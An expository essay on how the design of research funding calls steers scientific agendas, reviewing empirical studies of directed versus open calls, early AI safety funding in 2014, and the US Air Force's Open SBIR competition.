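# How the design of a research funding call shapes a young field's agenda

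## What a funding call is and how it can steer research

A funding call is a public invitation to apply for research money. Government agencies, charities and companies issue calls, which usually state what work the funder will pay for, who may apply, how much money is available and how the funder will choose among applicants. Some funders use the terms "request for proposals" or "request for applications" instead. In fields that depend on outside grants, a scientist who wins none may be unable to continue their research, so the terms of a call can affect which questions scientists study as well as who gets funded. How much they do so is uncertain. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed the sociological and policy research and concluded that scholars still knew little about how funding and other forms of governance change the content of science.

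Funding calls differ in who chooses the research problem. In an open call, which research councils also call "responsive mode", applicants choose the problem. In a directed call, the funder names the topics it will pay for. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2020), an economists' survey of how grants work, gives an example of each. The US National Science Foundation supported Ronald Rivest, then a young computer scientist at MIT, under the general title "concrete computational complexity". He and two colleagues used the money to develop the RSA cryptosystem, which the foundation had not anticipated. ARPA-E, a US agency for energy technology, saw a gap in power electronics and invited proposals for semiconductor devices that work at roughly 200 to 2,000 volts.

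Many calls fall somewhere between these two. In *Funding modes*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together Britain's seven research councils, separates "steered" calls, where the funder sets only the topic, from "managed" calls, which have further requirements. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, keeps broad "parent announcements" open for ideas that originate with researchers. Its requests for applications are much narrower. According to NIH's *Types of Notices of Funding Opportunities (NOFOs)*, each covers a well-defined scientific area and states the estimated amount of money set aside and number of awards.

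### From announcement to final report

NIH's *Grants Process Overview* gives a timetable for a typical application. Applicants start preparing at least six to eight weeks before they submit. In the first month after submission, staff check each application against NIH policy and assign it to an institute and a review group. Over the following months, outside scientists judge its merit, and an advisory council then does a second review. Awards go out between the seventh and tenth months. NIH monitors the project through reports, audits and site visits until it ends.

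At NIH, scientists on the review panel make recommendations, but the director of each institute decides what to fund. The director considers the panel's verdict, public health need and the balance of the institute's portfolio (all the projects it supports at one time). NIH tells newcomers that about 13% of research project applications succeeded in 2025.

Other funders reject some proposals before a full review. In a call for interdisciplinary research, UKRI (2023) first rejected outlines that did not span the subjects of more than one council. Three reviewers scored each remaining outline, and chairs looked again where scores diverged. UKRI then sifted the outlines by score and by the diversity of the resulting portfolio, and invited at most 300 applicants to write a full proposal. At the full stage, according to UKRI's *How we make decisions*, applicants can usually answer their reviewers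 before a panel compares the proposals. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* gives a median wait in 2025–26 of 195 days for open calls and 127 for directed ones. A research question can drop out at any of these points, and at several of them for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

### What the designer decides

Staff at the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council plan a directed call by defining its scope, agreeing a budget to match and then choosing a review process, according to UKRI's *How we allocate our research budget*. Each of these decisions can influence which research gets funded.

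Azoulay and Li advise funders to name topics when they know what output they want and can specify it. The US defence research agency DARPA can often do this because its parent department will buy the results. A health funder whose grants may take decades to yield a treatment usually cannot, and does better to let scientists propose topics. NIH has moved in that direction. Its active calls fell from more than 800 at the start of 2025 to fewer than 500 at the end. Lorsch (2026), in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*, explains that narrow calls left less room for unexpected ideas, took researchers time to tell apart, and sometimes drew no applications. Lorsch is an administrator explaining his own agency's policy, and he does not compare the science that broad and narrow calls produced.

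Budget and grant size determine how many projects a funder can support and how ambitious each can be. Small grants have long had critics. In 1937 Alan Gregg, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote that a scheme of short project grants amounted to "a huge dispensary of chicken feed". Eligibility rules determine who can apply. NIH, for example, gives special standing to "early stage investigators", who finished their training within the past ten years and have not yet won a substantial independent award from the agency.

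Choosing reviewers involves a trade-off between expertise and bias. Azoulay and Li cite a study of NIH panels in which reviewers favoured applicants from their own fields but were also better informed about them. Some funders now have applicants to a call review one another's proposals. UKRI has been expanding this approach, called distributed peer review, since October 2026.

The rule for combining judges' scores can change which proposals get funded. Suppose three judges mark two proposals out of ten. One gets 7, 7 and 7; the other gets 10, 8 and 2. Averaging puts the safe proposal ahead, by 7 to 6.7, but the divisive one wins if the funder backs any proposal with one enthusiastic champion. Azoulay and Li suggest that a programme seeking radical ideas might adopt the champion rule, and that averages suit the renewal of existing grants.

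The funder's last decision is the form of payment. A project grant pays in advance for a described piece of work, and the funder cannot reclaim the money if the work fails. A fellowship supports a person for a set period, usually with more freedom to change direction. A prize rewards a result already achieved. In 2006 the film company Netflix offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm and drew entries from more than 2,000 teams. It could do so because it had a numerical measure of success and data to share. Prize entrants cover their own costs until they win, which shuts out people without savings or an employer. Other prizes honour past work and give the winner money for more research. *Why Funding?*, the editorial to a journal issue on research funding, summarises a comparison by Franssen and colleagues, who found that large project grants imposed constraints on researchers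 that such prizes did not. A funder can combine any form of payment with an open or a directed call.

### Four routes from a call to an agenda

A funding call steers research most directly through the selection of proposals. For example, a foundation might invite work on soil and receive a hundred proposals, half on erosion and half on microbes. If its judges pick ten, eight of them on microbes, then for the next three years more people will study microbes and fewer will study erosion, unless the erosion teams find money elsewhere. This happens even though no applicant has changed topic. Selection also affects which proposals researchers write. In the interview studies that Gläser and Laudel reviewed, researchers expected panels to prefer mainstream, low-risk work close to an applicant's record, and they planned accordingly. Some started new lines of research quietly, with money from existing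 grants.

A funder can also pay people to change topic, but moving means giving up skills, equipment, reputation and time. Suppose a chemist needs £40,000 of preliminary work to write a credible proposal on batteries. A £300,000 grant with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth £30,000 to her on average, so she doesn't apply. At one in four it is worth £75,000, and she does. It would be easier for her to describe her existing work in the language of the call, which Gläser and Laudel call window dressing and regard as common. They also describe a comparison of national priority programmes in which Dutch scientists expanded the favoured specialities while Canadian scientists mostly used the money to continue their existing research. Measurements of topic change are also mixed. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites studies in which directed funding moved researchers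 temporarily, while Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports that the effect depends on the programme and may not show up in publications.

Newcomers have less to give up than established scientists when they enter a new area. If a call pays for ten doctoral students to work on volcanic ash, and four of them later run laboratories, those four groups will train students in the subject long after the grant has ended. Azoulay and Li draw on work by the economist Kyle Myers to suggest that a funder can move younger scientists into a new area more cheaply than established ones.

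The fourth route is the signalling effect, a change in what people work on because of the announcement itself, whether or not they win money. Say a charity offers £1 million for research on noise in the oceans and funds four teams out of forty. A journal editor notices the interest and plans a special issue, a department advertises a post, and several of the rejected teams carry on anyway. NIH now uses such signals on purpose. Its *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025) presents lists of subjects that interest the agency and states that these are "not funding opportunities", though an institute may choose to set money aside for a topic.

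The best recent evidence that a funder's signals reach researchers it does not fund comes from a case where the signal was discouraging. Early in 2025, news media published lists of words that US agencies were flagging in grant documents, including "diversity" and "climate crisis". Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, examined some 28,000 economics working papers from 2020 to mid-2026. At universities that relied more heavily on federal money, the share of papers with flagged words on gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to other US universities. The result held when they excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding. About half the drop came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects, so more than wording had changed. However, the effect halved and lost statistical significance when they classed authors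 by their own university alone. The government was also cancelling grants at the time, and fear of losing money influences researchers more than hope of winning it, so a funding call may have a weaker effect.

### Young fields, and AI safety in 2014

A field is young when few people work in it and they have not agreed on which problems matter or what would count as solving one. It usually has no journals of its own, no programme at a public agency and very few funders. One call can therefore have more influence, because there is little other funding to offset it. In 2001 the US government barred federal funding for research on new human embryonic stem-cell lines. American work with such cells declined until 2003, then recovered, largely because elite universities had other sources of money and other researchers worked with partners abroad. A field with one or two funders does not have those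 alternatives.

A funder can also supply the standards that a young field lacks. In 1958 NIH created a review panel for genetics. Besides scoring proposals, its members organised symposia and produced volumes that codified the methods of genetics research. Azoulay and Li report that the number of applications grew roughly tenfold within twenty years, though genetics was advancing fast anyway, so the panel was not the only cause. Funding does not always unify a new field, however. Gläser and Laudel cite a finding that researchers in nanotechnology and synthetic biology stayed rooted in their original disciplines under the new label.

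AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, especially advanced ones, was a very young field in 2014. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that two institutes did almost all the work that year and spent $1.75 million between them. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford concentrated on "macrostrategy", broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects, and did a little technical research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California followed a single technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which underlies later AI systems. In the same year, the US National Science Foundation spent $184.87 million on its division for information and intelligent systems, according to AI Impacts. A new call worth $1 million a year would have raised spending on AI safety by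 more than half, but the division's spending by only about half of one per cent.

The $1.75 million figure depends on which work is counted. It covers organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk to human survival from machine superintelligence, and leaves out computer scientists who worked on the verification or control of software for other reasons. Few funders thought of AI safety as a field. Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) later became its largest philanthropic supporter, but made it a focus area only in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. That was a year after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, made its first grants for AI safety research.

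### Why influence is hard to measure

Suppose that five years after a directed call, the winners publish mostly on its topics. They may have applied because they already meant to work on those topics, and the judges may have picked the most committed applicants, so the funder can't assume that the call caused the pattern. A difference that existed before the money and would have appeared without it is a selection effect.

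Comparing a whole country before and after a change in funding does not solve the problem. In 1989 Spain began raising the salaries of academics who published in international journals, and publications rose. One team of analysts credited the scheme, but another then showed that Spanish researchers outside it had increased their output by a similar amount.

A matched comparison addresses selection at the level of individuals. The analyst records what the funder could have known about each applicant, such as field, career stage, past grants and earlier papers, and pairs each funded researcher with an unfunded one who looks the same on those points. If the funded researcher's share of papers on the call's topic rises from 10% to 30%, and the partner's from 10% to 25%, the estimated effect is five percentage points. The method can miss differences the analyst cannot record, such as a private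 decision to change direction made before the call came out.

Regression discontinuity uses the funding cut-off instead. If a panel funds every proposal that scores 80 or more out of 100, applicants at 79 and 81 are nearly alike except for the money, so the analyst can attribute a later gap between them to the grant with some confidence. Studies that found low agreement between reviewers of the same proposal support this comparison, since a two-point difference may be little more than luck. However, the method needs many applicants near the cut-off and does not measure the grant's effect on those far above it. It also weakens when staff fund proposals out of order, as many agencies allow, or when applicants who narrowly miss get funded elsewhere.

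Both methods compare one researcher with another, so they can miss a signalling effect. Rejected applicants read the same announcement as the winners, and if it moved both equally towards the topic, the estimated effect is zero even though the call changed what they all do. The methods can also overstate a call's effect on the field. A grant may let one of two rivals publish first, which looks like a large effect on her but adds nothing to the field. Azoulay and Li therefore recommend comparing whole fields when the funder cares about a field, for example clinical trials in diabetes against trials in similar diseases. They would also like funders to screen out weak proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery, which would remove selection effects from the comparison, but few funders have been willing to test their own practices in this way. All of these designs are hardest to use in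 young fields, because a small call has few applicants near its cut-off and a new subject has few similar subjects to compare it with.

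## Whether directed calls change what researchers work on

A directed call changes a field's agenda only if some of the people who answer it would otherwise have worked on something else. Five studies published since 2020 have tried to measure how often this happens, with results ranging from a clear shift to no detectable shift. All five rely on topic similarity, a number computed from text or citations that measures how close a researcher's papers are to the subject of a call or to the researcher's earlier work.

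### The price of a change of direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get a biomedical scientist to work on a new topic, using NIH records of which scientists responded to which requests for applications.

To measure how far a scientist stood from a request, Myers used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles. It gives each topic *j* in a document *x* a weight:

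w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

Here λ depends on how many times the topic occurs in the document, and f is how often it occurs in the literature as a whole. The algorithm scores the similarity of two documents by multiplying their weights for each topic and adding up the results. Rare topics therefore add more to the score than common ones. If a call and a scientist's papers share a topic that occurs in 100 articles, that topic adds a hundred times as much as an equally prominent topic that occurs in 10,000.

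Larger budgets attracted applicants to a funding call, but scientists' similarity to the call influenced applications far more. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published results, being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

Myers used these two responses to estimate the price of getting scientists to change topics. In his fuller model, a scientist applies if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The gain depends on the money available, the number of rivals and how well the scientist fits the topic. A better fit also lowers the cost. The model has to include rivals because a bigger budget attracts more of them, and ignoring this would make scientists seem less responsive to money than they are.

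Myers found that a funder must offer about four times as much expected funding to move a scientist one standard deviation away from their previous work. The funder could do this by quadrupling the grant, or by doubling both the grant and the chance of winning it. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Her average next project would be about as close to the Zika trial as a study of a DNA vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV. A trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species would be one standard deviation closer. She would find the two projects equally attractive if the SIV study carried four times the expected funding. That is a large increase given how similar the two projects look to an outsider.

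Switching topics can be expensive, since a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. Researchers who switch also lose some of the benefit of their existing knowledge and reputation. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* reviews a study in which researchers who switched topics received fewer citations, and another in which sociologists who kept publishing near the subject of their dissertation were more likely to become supervisors. These disadvantages may be temporary, however, as two other studies in the review found that scientists did well when they concentrated on a few subjects at a time but changed subjects over a career.

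NIH staff told Myers that they issue requests to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and a former director of its mental health institute described the requests as a way to open up neglected fields. The fourfold price may therefore apply to topics that scientists already tend to avoid, and drawing them to a fashionable subject could cost less. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. But if those scientists already worked near the topic, the call did not redirect them.

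### What happens when the grant ends

*Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) examines what grant holders went on to publish, since an application shows only what they proposed to work on. The study covers 10,475 British researchers in physics, engineering and bioscience, some with grants from directed calls and others with grants from open ones. It pairs researchers who were similar before the award, groups publications into topics by finding clusters of papers that cite one another, and tracks how each person's output was spread across the clusters before, during and after the grant.

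Suppose an engineer publishes 70% of her papers on combustion and 30% on batteries. She wins a grant for battery research, and while it lasts the split is 50–50. Three years after it ends, the split is 65–35. Her measured shift toward batteries is 20 percentage points at the end of the grant but only five points three years later.

Madsen and Nielsen found that researchers with directed grants changed their interests slightly more than those with open grants, but both groups tended to drift back towards their old subjects when the grants ended. Directed grants did not make researchers' work more diverse. Everyone in the sample had won a grant, so the comparison isolates the effect of the type of call but cannot show what the same people would have done without a grant.

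The Research on Research Institute made a similar comparison in 2026, using grants from the Research Council of Norway and the Swiss National Science Foundation, and found that topics changed gradually and by similar amounts under directed and open grants. Papers that acknowledged a directed grant did have a more distinctive focus, but they were only part of what their authors published.

In *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, presented at a conference in 2025, Brady, Traag and colleagues described the project's method. The project then also covered a Danish foundation, and its sample held more than 10,000 grants from 100 directed programmes and more than 80,000 from 70 open ones. For each topic, the team compared a researcher's tendency to publish on it before and after the award. Many researchers publish only one or two papers on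 a given topic, so a single article can make the change look dramatic. The team therefore used a statistical correction that pulls such estimates towards a moderate value. They also compared the changes under directed grants with the ordinary rate of change under open ones, because scientific fields change anyway.

The breadth of the sample is also a weakness. The institute notes that funders use the label "targeted" for programmes with very different aims, so a pooled average can hide a few that worked. The analysis also leaves out patents, contracts and other exchanges with society, which some of the programmes were meant to produce. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that the results cast doubt on whether directed calls can have a big effect on academia, but the institute says its findings do not show that targeted funding is ineffective.

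Researchers' accounts help to explain why the effect of a grant fades. One medical researcher quoted in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* said that scientists write large proposals to bring in income, then use a small part of it for the basic research they care about. In an article included in Madsen's 2021 dissertation on Danish and British funding, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives*, Madsen and Kaare Aagaard warn of the same window dressing that Gläser and Laudel describe. Citing Gläser, Madsen and Aagaard add that a funder may steer science most effectively by declining to fund certain topics. That fits the economics working papers described earlier, where the discouraging signal from Washington had a measurable effect.

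### Rejected applicants in Sweden

None of these comparisons includes rejected applicants. Mancuso and Broström (2026) included them in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, using records of directed calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent funder of science, engineering and medicine. They found that funded and rejected applicants moved towards a call's topic at similar rates.

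An earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), describes the calls and their applicants. The foundation ran 21 such calls between 2011 and 2018 and received 1,234 applications from 931 people. It sent about half of the applications to outside reviewers and funded 152. For each call, Mancuso and Broström also identified potential applicants who did not apply, defined as anyone with a Swedish affiliation who had published in the call's subject areas within a year of it. The median call had about 6,000 of them.

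One study measured how similar the text of each call was to the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers. It used latent semantic analysis, which starts from a table of which words occur in which documents and compresses it into a smaller number of underlying topics, here 200. Two texts can then count as similar even if they use different words. The study matched applicants with non-applicants on seniority, gender, publication record, past applications and similarity to the call in each of the five preceding years, then compared how much each group's work changed.

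Over the five years after a call, applicants moved towards its topic by 0.123 of a standard deviation more than comparable non-applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, this would take a scientist from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. Rejected applicants moved by 0.116 more than non-applicants. The difference between rejected applicants and winners was 0.016, with rejected applicants moving more, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Winners did not publish significantly more papers than rejected applicants, so additional papers on other topics were not masking a shift in the winners' work.

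With only 152 winners, the study could easily miss a modest effect of the money. Mancuso and Broström also followed only the lead applicants, so they would have missed any doctoral students and postdocs who spent years on the call's topic under a grant and then stayed with it. They did find that younger male winners tended to move away from the call's topic relative to rejected applicants, perhaps because these men were quick to take up the next subject. But they tested many subgroups, and this estimate was only weakly significant.

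Myers found a different result at NIH. According to Mancuso and Broström, winning applicants moved towards the requested topic more than rejected applicants did, but the difference faded after about five years.

### Newcomers to energy research

The clearest evidence that funded scientists change what they work on comes from the United States. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) matched academics who held grants from the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with similar researchers, and compared the texts of their publications over time. After the award, the funded scientists' work moved closer to the grant's topic than their matches' work did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, the energy agency that set out to bring scientists from other subjects into clean energy, and smaller for general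 calls from the National Science Foundation.

ARPA-E's result and Myers's finding that distant scientists seldom apply can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A few outsiders may respond to a call aimed at them, and their research has more room to shift. A battery chemist who wins a grant for battery chemistry can hardly move closer to its topic, while a specialist in radar chips who wins an ARPA-E grant can change a great deal. Some of the gap between the agencies may therefore reflect how close their grantees' earlier work was to the topics funded. ARPA-E may also have been good at finding people who were ready to change topics. The matched controls cannot settle whether it was, because matching doesn't account for researchers' private intentions.

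These measurements also leave out the research that established scientists abandon when they move to a new priority. The Sloan Foundation, which funded research by Popp and his co-author Daniel Acuna on this question, pointed out this loss. A funder can avoid it by training new people instead. Dugoua (2025) notes in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists* that economic models of energy research often assume a fixed supply of researchers. She is testing that assumption with American doctoral dissertations on energy technology from 1980 to 2020.

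### Why the results differ

| Study | Groups compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | Scientists near to and far from a call | Whether they applied | Applications fell steeply with distance |
| Madsen and Nielsen | Holders of directed and open grants | Topics of their papers before, during and after | Slightly larger shift under directed grants, then a return |
| Mancuso and Broström | Winners, rejected applicants and non-applicants | Similarity of their papers to the call over five years | Applicants moved; winners moved no more than the rejected |
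| Research on Research Institute | Holders of directed and open grants | Topics of their papers before, during and after | No clear extra shift |
| Popp and colleagues | Funded scientists and matched controls | Similarity of their papers to the grant topic | Funded scientists moved, most of all under ARPA-E |

The estimated effect of a call can depend heavily on the comparison group. Suppose that over five years the winners of a call on hydrogen storage raise hydrogen's share of their papers by 12 percentage points, rejected applicants by 11, and similar scientists who never applied by two. Comparing winners with non-applicants gives an effect of ten points, while comparing them with rejected applicants gives one point. Both calculations are correct, and the American and Swedish results could differ for this reason.

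Another problem with using open grants as the benchmark is that researchers change course under them too. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, interviewed 21 biomedical scientists and found that projects commonly changed direction between the award and the publications because of accidents, failures, new collaborators or institutional pressure. Several mentioned malaria researchers whose employers had redeployed them to COVID. If holders of directed and open grants each shifted a fifth of their output, but the directed group moved towards subjects the funder picked while the open group scattered, a test of whether directed grants produce larger shifts would find no difference, even though the funder had changed what the field studies. The Norwegian and Swiss result therefore doesn't rule out steering, but the shifts were limited under both kinds of grant, so any steering was small.

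Funders can change proposals more easily than the papers that come from a grant, and those papers more easily than everything the grant holder writes. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European Union and NIH programmes and concludes that strategic priorities clearly reshaped the funded projects but had a more moderate effect on the resulting publications. A funder that checks only whether its funded projects match its strategy will therefore overestimate its influence.

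A study that ends too early can miss researchers going back to their old topics. Madsen and Nielsen's grantees had moved furthest from theirs while the funding lasted, and they moved back afterwards. The Swedish effect stopped growing around the third year, and the data end at the fifth, so nobody knows whether those applicants later went back too.

Recruitment may also affect how far a call shifts what researchers work on. Four of the five studies deal mostly with ordinary programmes, whose applicants tend to work near the topic already. Popp and colleagues found the largest shift at the one agency that sought outsiders. That is a single agency in a single field, but it fits Myers's result, because a call that attracts only nearby scientists can change their direction only a little.

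### Did the Swedish calls move anyone?

Rejected applicants moved towards the topic even though they received nothing from the foundation. One explanation is a signalling effect, in which scientists developed ideas and partnerships while answering the call and then pursued them with other money. Mancuso and Broström favoured this explanation in 2023, when they concluded that issuing the call, not the grants, caused the change. In their 2026 paper, they add that they do not claim to have separated the effect of the calls from a selection effect, since the applicants may already have been heading towards the topic.

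Some evidence supports signalling. In the five years before a call, the published work of applicants and their matches followed parallel trends, and applicants showed no sign of shifting early. The authors also cite a study of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research, in which applicants increased their output more than comparable scientists, whether or not they won funding. If non-applicants read the Swedish calls and also shifted slightly, the comparison understates the effect of signalling.

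But the calls could have produced the same pattern by selecting researchers who were already changing direction. A paper appears a year or more after its author decides to write it, so the publications of a scientist who changed direction shortly before a call would not yet have shown the change. The authors argue that applicants had little room to propose work already under way, because the foundation had specified the topic. But several of the topics were very broad. One call was entitled "Applied mathematics" and another "Materials Science research", and a materials scientist could answer the second without changing their research. Forskningspolitikk's *How project funding contributes to science society communication* describes directed calls as a message that lets researchers who are already interested tailor their work, which would mean that the calls mainly reach the people who need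 the least persuasion.

Mancuso and Broström tried to tell the explanations apart by looking at effort. The foundation screened out weak or off-topic proposals before review, and applicants who passed the screening moved somewhat more than those who did not. The test does not separate the explanations, because this result is expected both if writing a serious proposal changes a scientist's interests and if the screening picked out the people who were already most committed to the topic.

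A third possibility is that money did matter, but the rejected applicants found it elsewhere. The data do not include their other grants. If most of them won support from another Swedish funder with similar priorities, the equal movement shows only that this foundation's grants were replaceable. Mancuso and Broström therefore went further than the evidence allows when they suggested in 2023 that funders might relax their control over grantees because the call itself has most of the influence on what researchers study.

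A funder could test the signalling account directly by listing equally promising topics, issuing calls on a random half, and tracking the literature on all of them, including papers by people who never applied. Myers came close when he compared biomedical subject terms that appeared in NIH requests with terms that did not, but NIH did not choose its topics at random. Until a funder runs such an experiment, the Swedish result is good evidence that applicants and their topics move together, but weak evidence that the call causes this.

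### From mature fields to young ones

All five studies cover established sciences. A young field has few other funders, so rejected applicants would find it harder to carry on, and the gap between them and the winners may be wider than it was in Sweden. The money could then matter more and the signal less.

Researchers funded to work in a young field may be more or less likely to return to their old topics than grant holders in mature sciences were. Their old discipline has jobs and a settled career path, which should make returning more attractive when the grant runs out. But if the young field gains posts and students while the grant lasts, they have a reason to stay that grant holders in mature sciences lacked. None of the studies can show whether returning or staying is more common.

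The difficulty of switching topics will also vary by field. The fourfold price comes from biomedicine, where instruments are expensive. A field that needs mainly mathematics or software requires less equipment, though newcomers still have to learn the subject and earn a reputation. They may have less catching up to do, because nobody in a new field has twenty years' experience. *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, a study of nearly a million biomedical papers, found that a team's accumulated work on a topic was much more strongly associated with citation success than its degree of specialisation was. If that holds in other fields, early entrants can build an advantage that later ones will struggle to match.

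The evidence that a young field should simply recruit young people is weaker than it looks. The Swedish study followed lead applicants, and the British, Norwegian and Swiss studies followed grant holders, so none of them observed the students whom the grants trained. Dugoua also cites her earlier co-authored work, in which new inventors responded less than those already working on clean technology. Students who have not yet chosen a subject may be easy to attract, but people at the start of a career have reasons to stay close to what they know.

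Measuring a call's effect is also harder in a young field, because text and citation methods need a literature large enough to have its own vocabulary and clusters. When Myers ran the abstract of his economics paper through software built to index biomedical articles, it labelled the paper with "elasticity" in the physical sense, the recovery of a stretched material. A new field is prone to similar errors. Its first papers may be classified under the parent discipline, or an old project may look new because its author has adopted the call's vocabulary, a problem that early AI safety grants also raised.

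Directed calls may make their largest difference across a whole field, where comparisons of individuals cannot detect it. In Denmark, Madsen and Aagaard saw indications that private foundations could start a cycle by giving some researchers and topics an early lead, after which public funders backed the same people. Many such cycles run at once in a mature science and partly offset each other, but in a field with a few dozen researchers, one call could start the only cycle, and the field's agenda could depend heavily on whom that call brought in. ARPA-E looked for newcomers with calls on problems it had named, whereas the US Air Force later tried to attract them by letting applicants choose the problem.

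## Open and specified topics at the US Air Force

The Air Force made this change inside the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982. Federal agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for small companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Eleven agencies do so, and they committed $4.4 billion in fiscal year 2022. A company first competes for a small Phase I award to test whether an idea is feasible, and can then compete for a larger Phase II award to build a prototype. After Phase II, the company needs money from outside the programme.

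Until 2018 the Air Force specified the products it wanted, often in great detail. One topic was "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". Policymakers worried that the programme produced little that the military used and that the same companies kept winning. During the 2010s, companies that had won nothing from the Defense Department's programme in the previous three years received only 20–25% of its Phase I money.

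In May 2018 the Air Force added an Open competition. The solicitation invited "solutions that may fall outside the Air Force's current fields of focus", and a firm could propose any technology it thought the service might use. The Air Force kept its narrow topics, known as Conventional. One round in 2019 had 61 Conventional topics and one Open topic.

An Open winner received about $50,000 for three months' work, versus $150,000 for nine months under a Conventional topic. The Open award paid for a report on whether the winner could develop the technology with an Air Force unit that might buy it. The Air Force received an average of 275 proposals per Open topic and funded 147, compared with 14 proposals and two or three awards per Conventional topic. An Open topic therefore cost about $7 million, roughly as much as twenty Conventional ones.

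### Firms on either side of the line

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two competitions using Air Force records that include the losing proposals and their scores, neither of which is public. The records cover 21,365 proposals from 2003 to 2019, with some years missing. The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of the four authors, Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell held an unpaid Defense Department post to do the research.

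In both competitions, officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the three scores and funded the highest-scoring proposals in each topic until the topic's budget ran out. This allowed a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above the funding line in each topic with firms just below it.

The method fails if officials can push favoured firms over the line, but that would have been difficult here because no official controlled all three scores. In addition, 81% of applicants had at least one score that overlapped with the other group's range. Firms on either side of the line also looked alike beforehand. Of 22 comparisons of age, size, past patents and similar traits, only one showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce.

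In simplified form, the authors estimated this equation:

Y = β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + controls

Y is an outcome, such as whether the firm later won a military contract. Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and Open is 1 in the Open competition and 0 otherwise. The effect of winning a Conventional award is β₁, and the effect of winning an Open award is β₁ + β₂. The controls include the topic, so the estimate compares firms that answered the same call. For military contracts, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points and β₂ was 20.0, so winning an Open award raised the chance of a contract by 11.4 points.

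### What the awards did

| Outcome by early 2023 | Average for all applicants | Effect of a Conventional award | Effect of an Open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 points (not significant) | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 (not significant) | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 (weakly significant) | +8.9 |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | −1.4 (not significant) | +7.0 |
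| Repeat SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 (weakly significant) | −0.7 (no effect) |

A patent's originality score is 1 − Σc², where c is the share of its citations that go to each technology class. A patent that cites only one class scores 0, and one that splits its citations equally among four classes scores 0.75. Howell and colleagues called a patent highly original if it scored above the median.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The margins of error are wide, and part of the gap between the programmes comes from the negative estimates for Conventional awards, which account for about half of the 17.6-point gap in patents. In an analysis of all 21,365 proposals that controlled for the firms' age, size and technology, the effect on military contracts was −2.0 points for Conventional awards and +7.4 for Open ones. The Open programme still had the larger effect, but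 the gap was less than half the original.

The authors think a $50,000 Open award can do so much because it lets a firm prove to the military, and then to investors, that a technology has a large potential customer. One of their examples, Aevum, an Alabama company that designs drone-launched rockets, supports this. Aevum won an Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September, before its three-month study would normally have ended. The award can hardly have paid for the technology behind the contract, though it may have helped Aevum find its buyer. The contract data also identify the firm but not the technology, so a later contract may have nothing to do with the funded idea.

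The best-known Open winner is Anduril, a maker of military software and hardware that received its first government contract through the programme in 2019. It had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. But Anduril also had venture capital, and nobody can know how it would have done without the award.

### Repeat winners

Conventional awards mainly led to more SBIR awards. This effect is only weakly significant in the main sample, but it is much more certain in the records from 2003 to 2016, before the Open competition began. In those years, Howell and colleagues found that winning raised the chance of repeat awards by 5.7 percentage points. They again found no gains in contracts, venture capital or patents, so the Open competition cannot have caused the Conventional programme's poor results by drawing away its best projects.

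Critics call firms that depend on these awards "SBIR mills". *Small Business Research Programs* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, identified 22 companies that each won at least 50 Phase II awards between 2011 and 2020. They made up less than 1% of Phase II winners but received 11% of the awards overall and 17% of those from the Defense Department. On average they did no better than other winners, and sometimes worse, on measures of the programme's goals.

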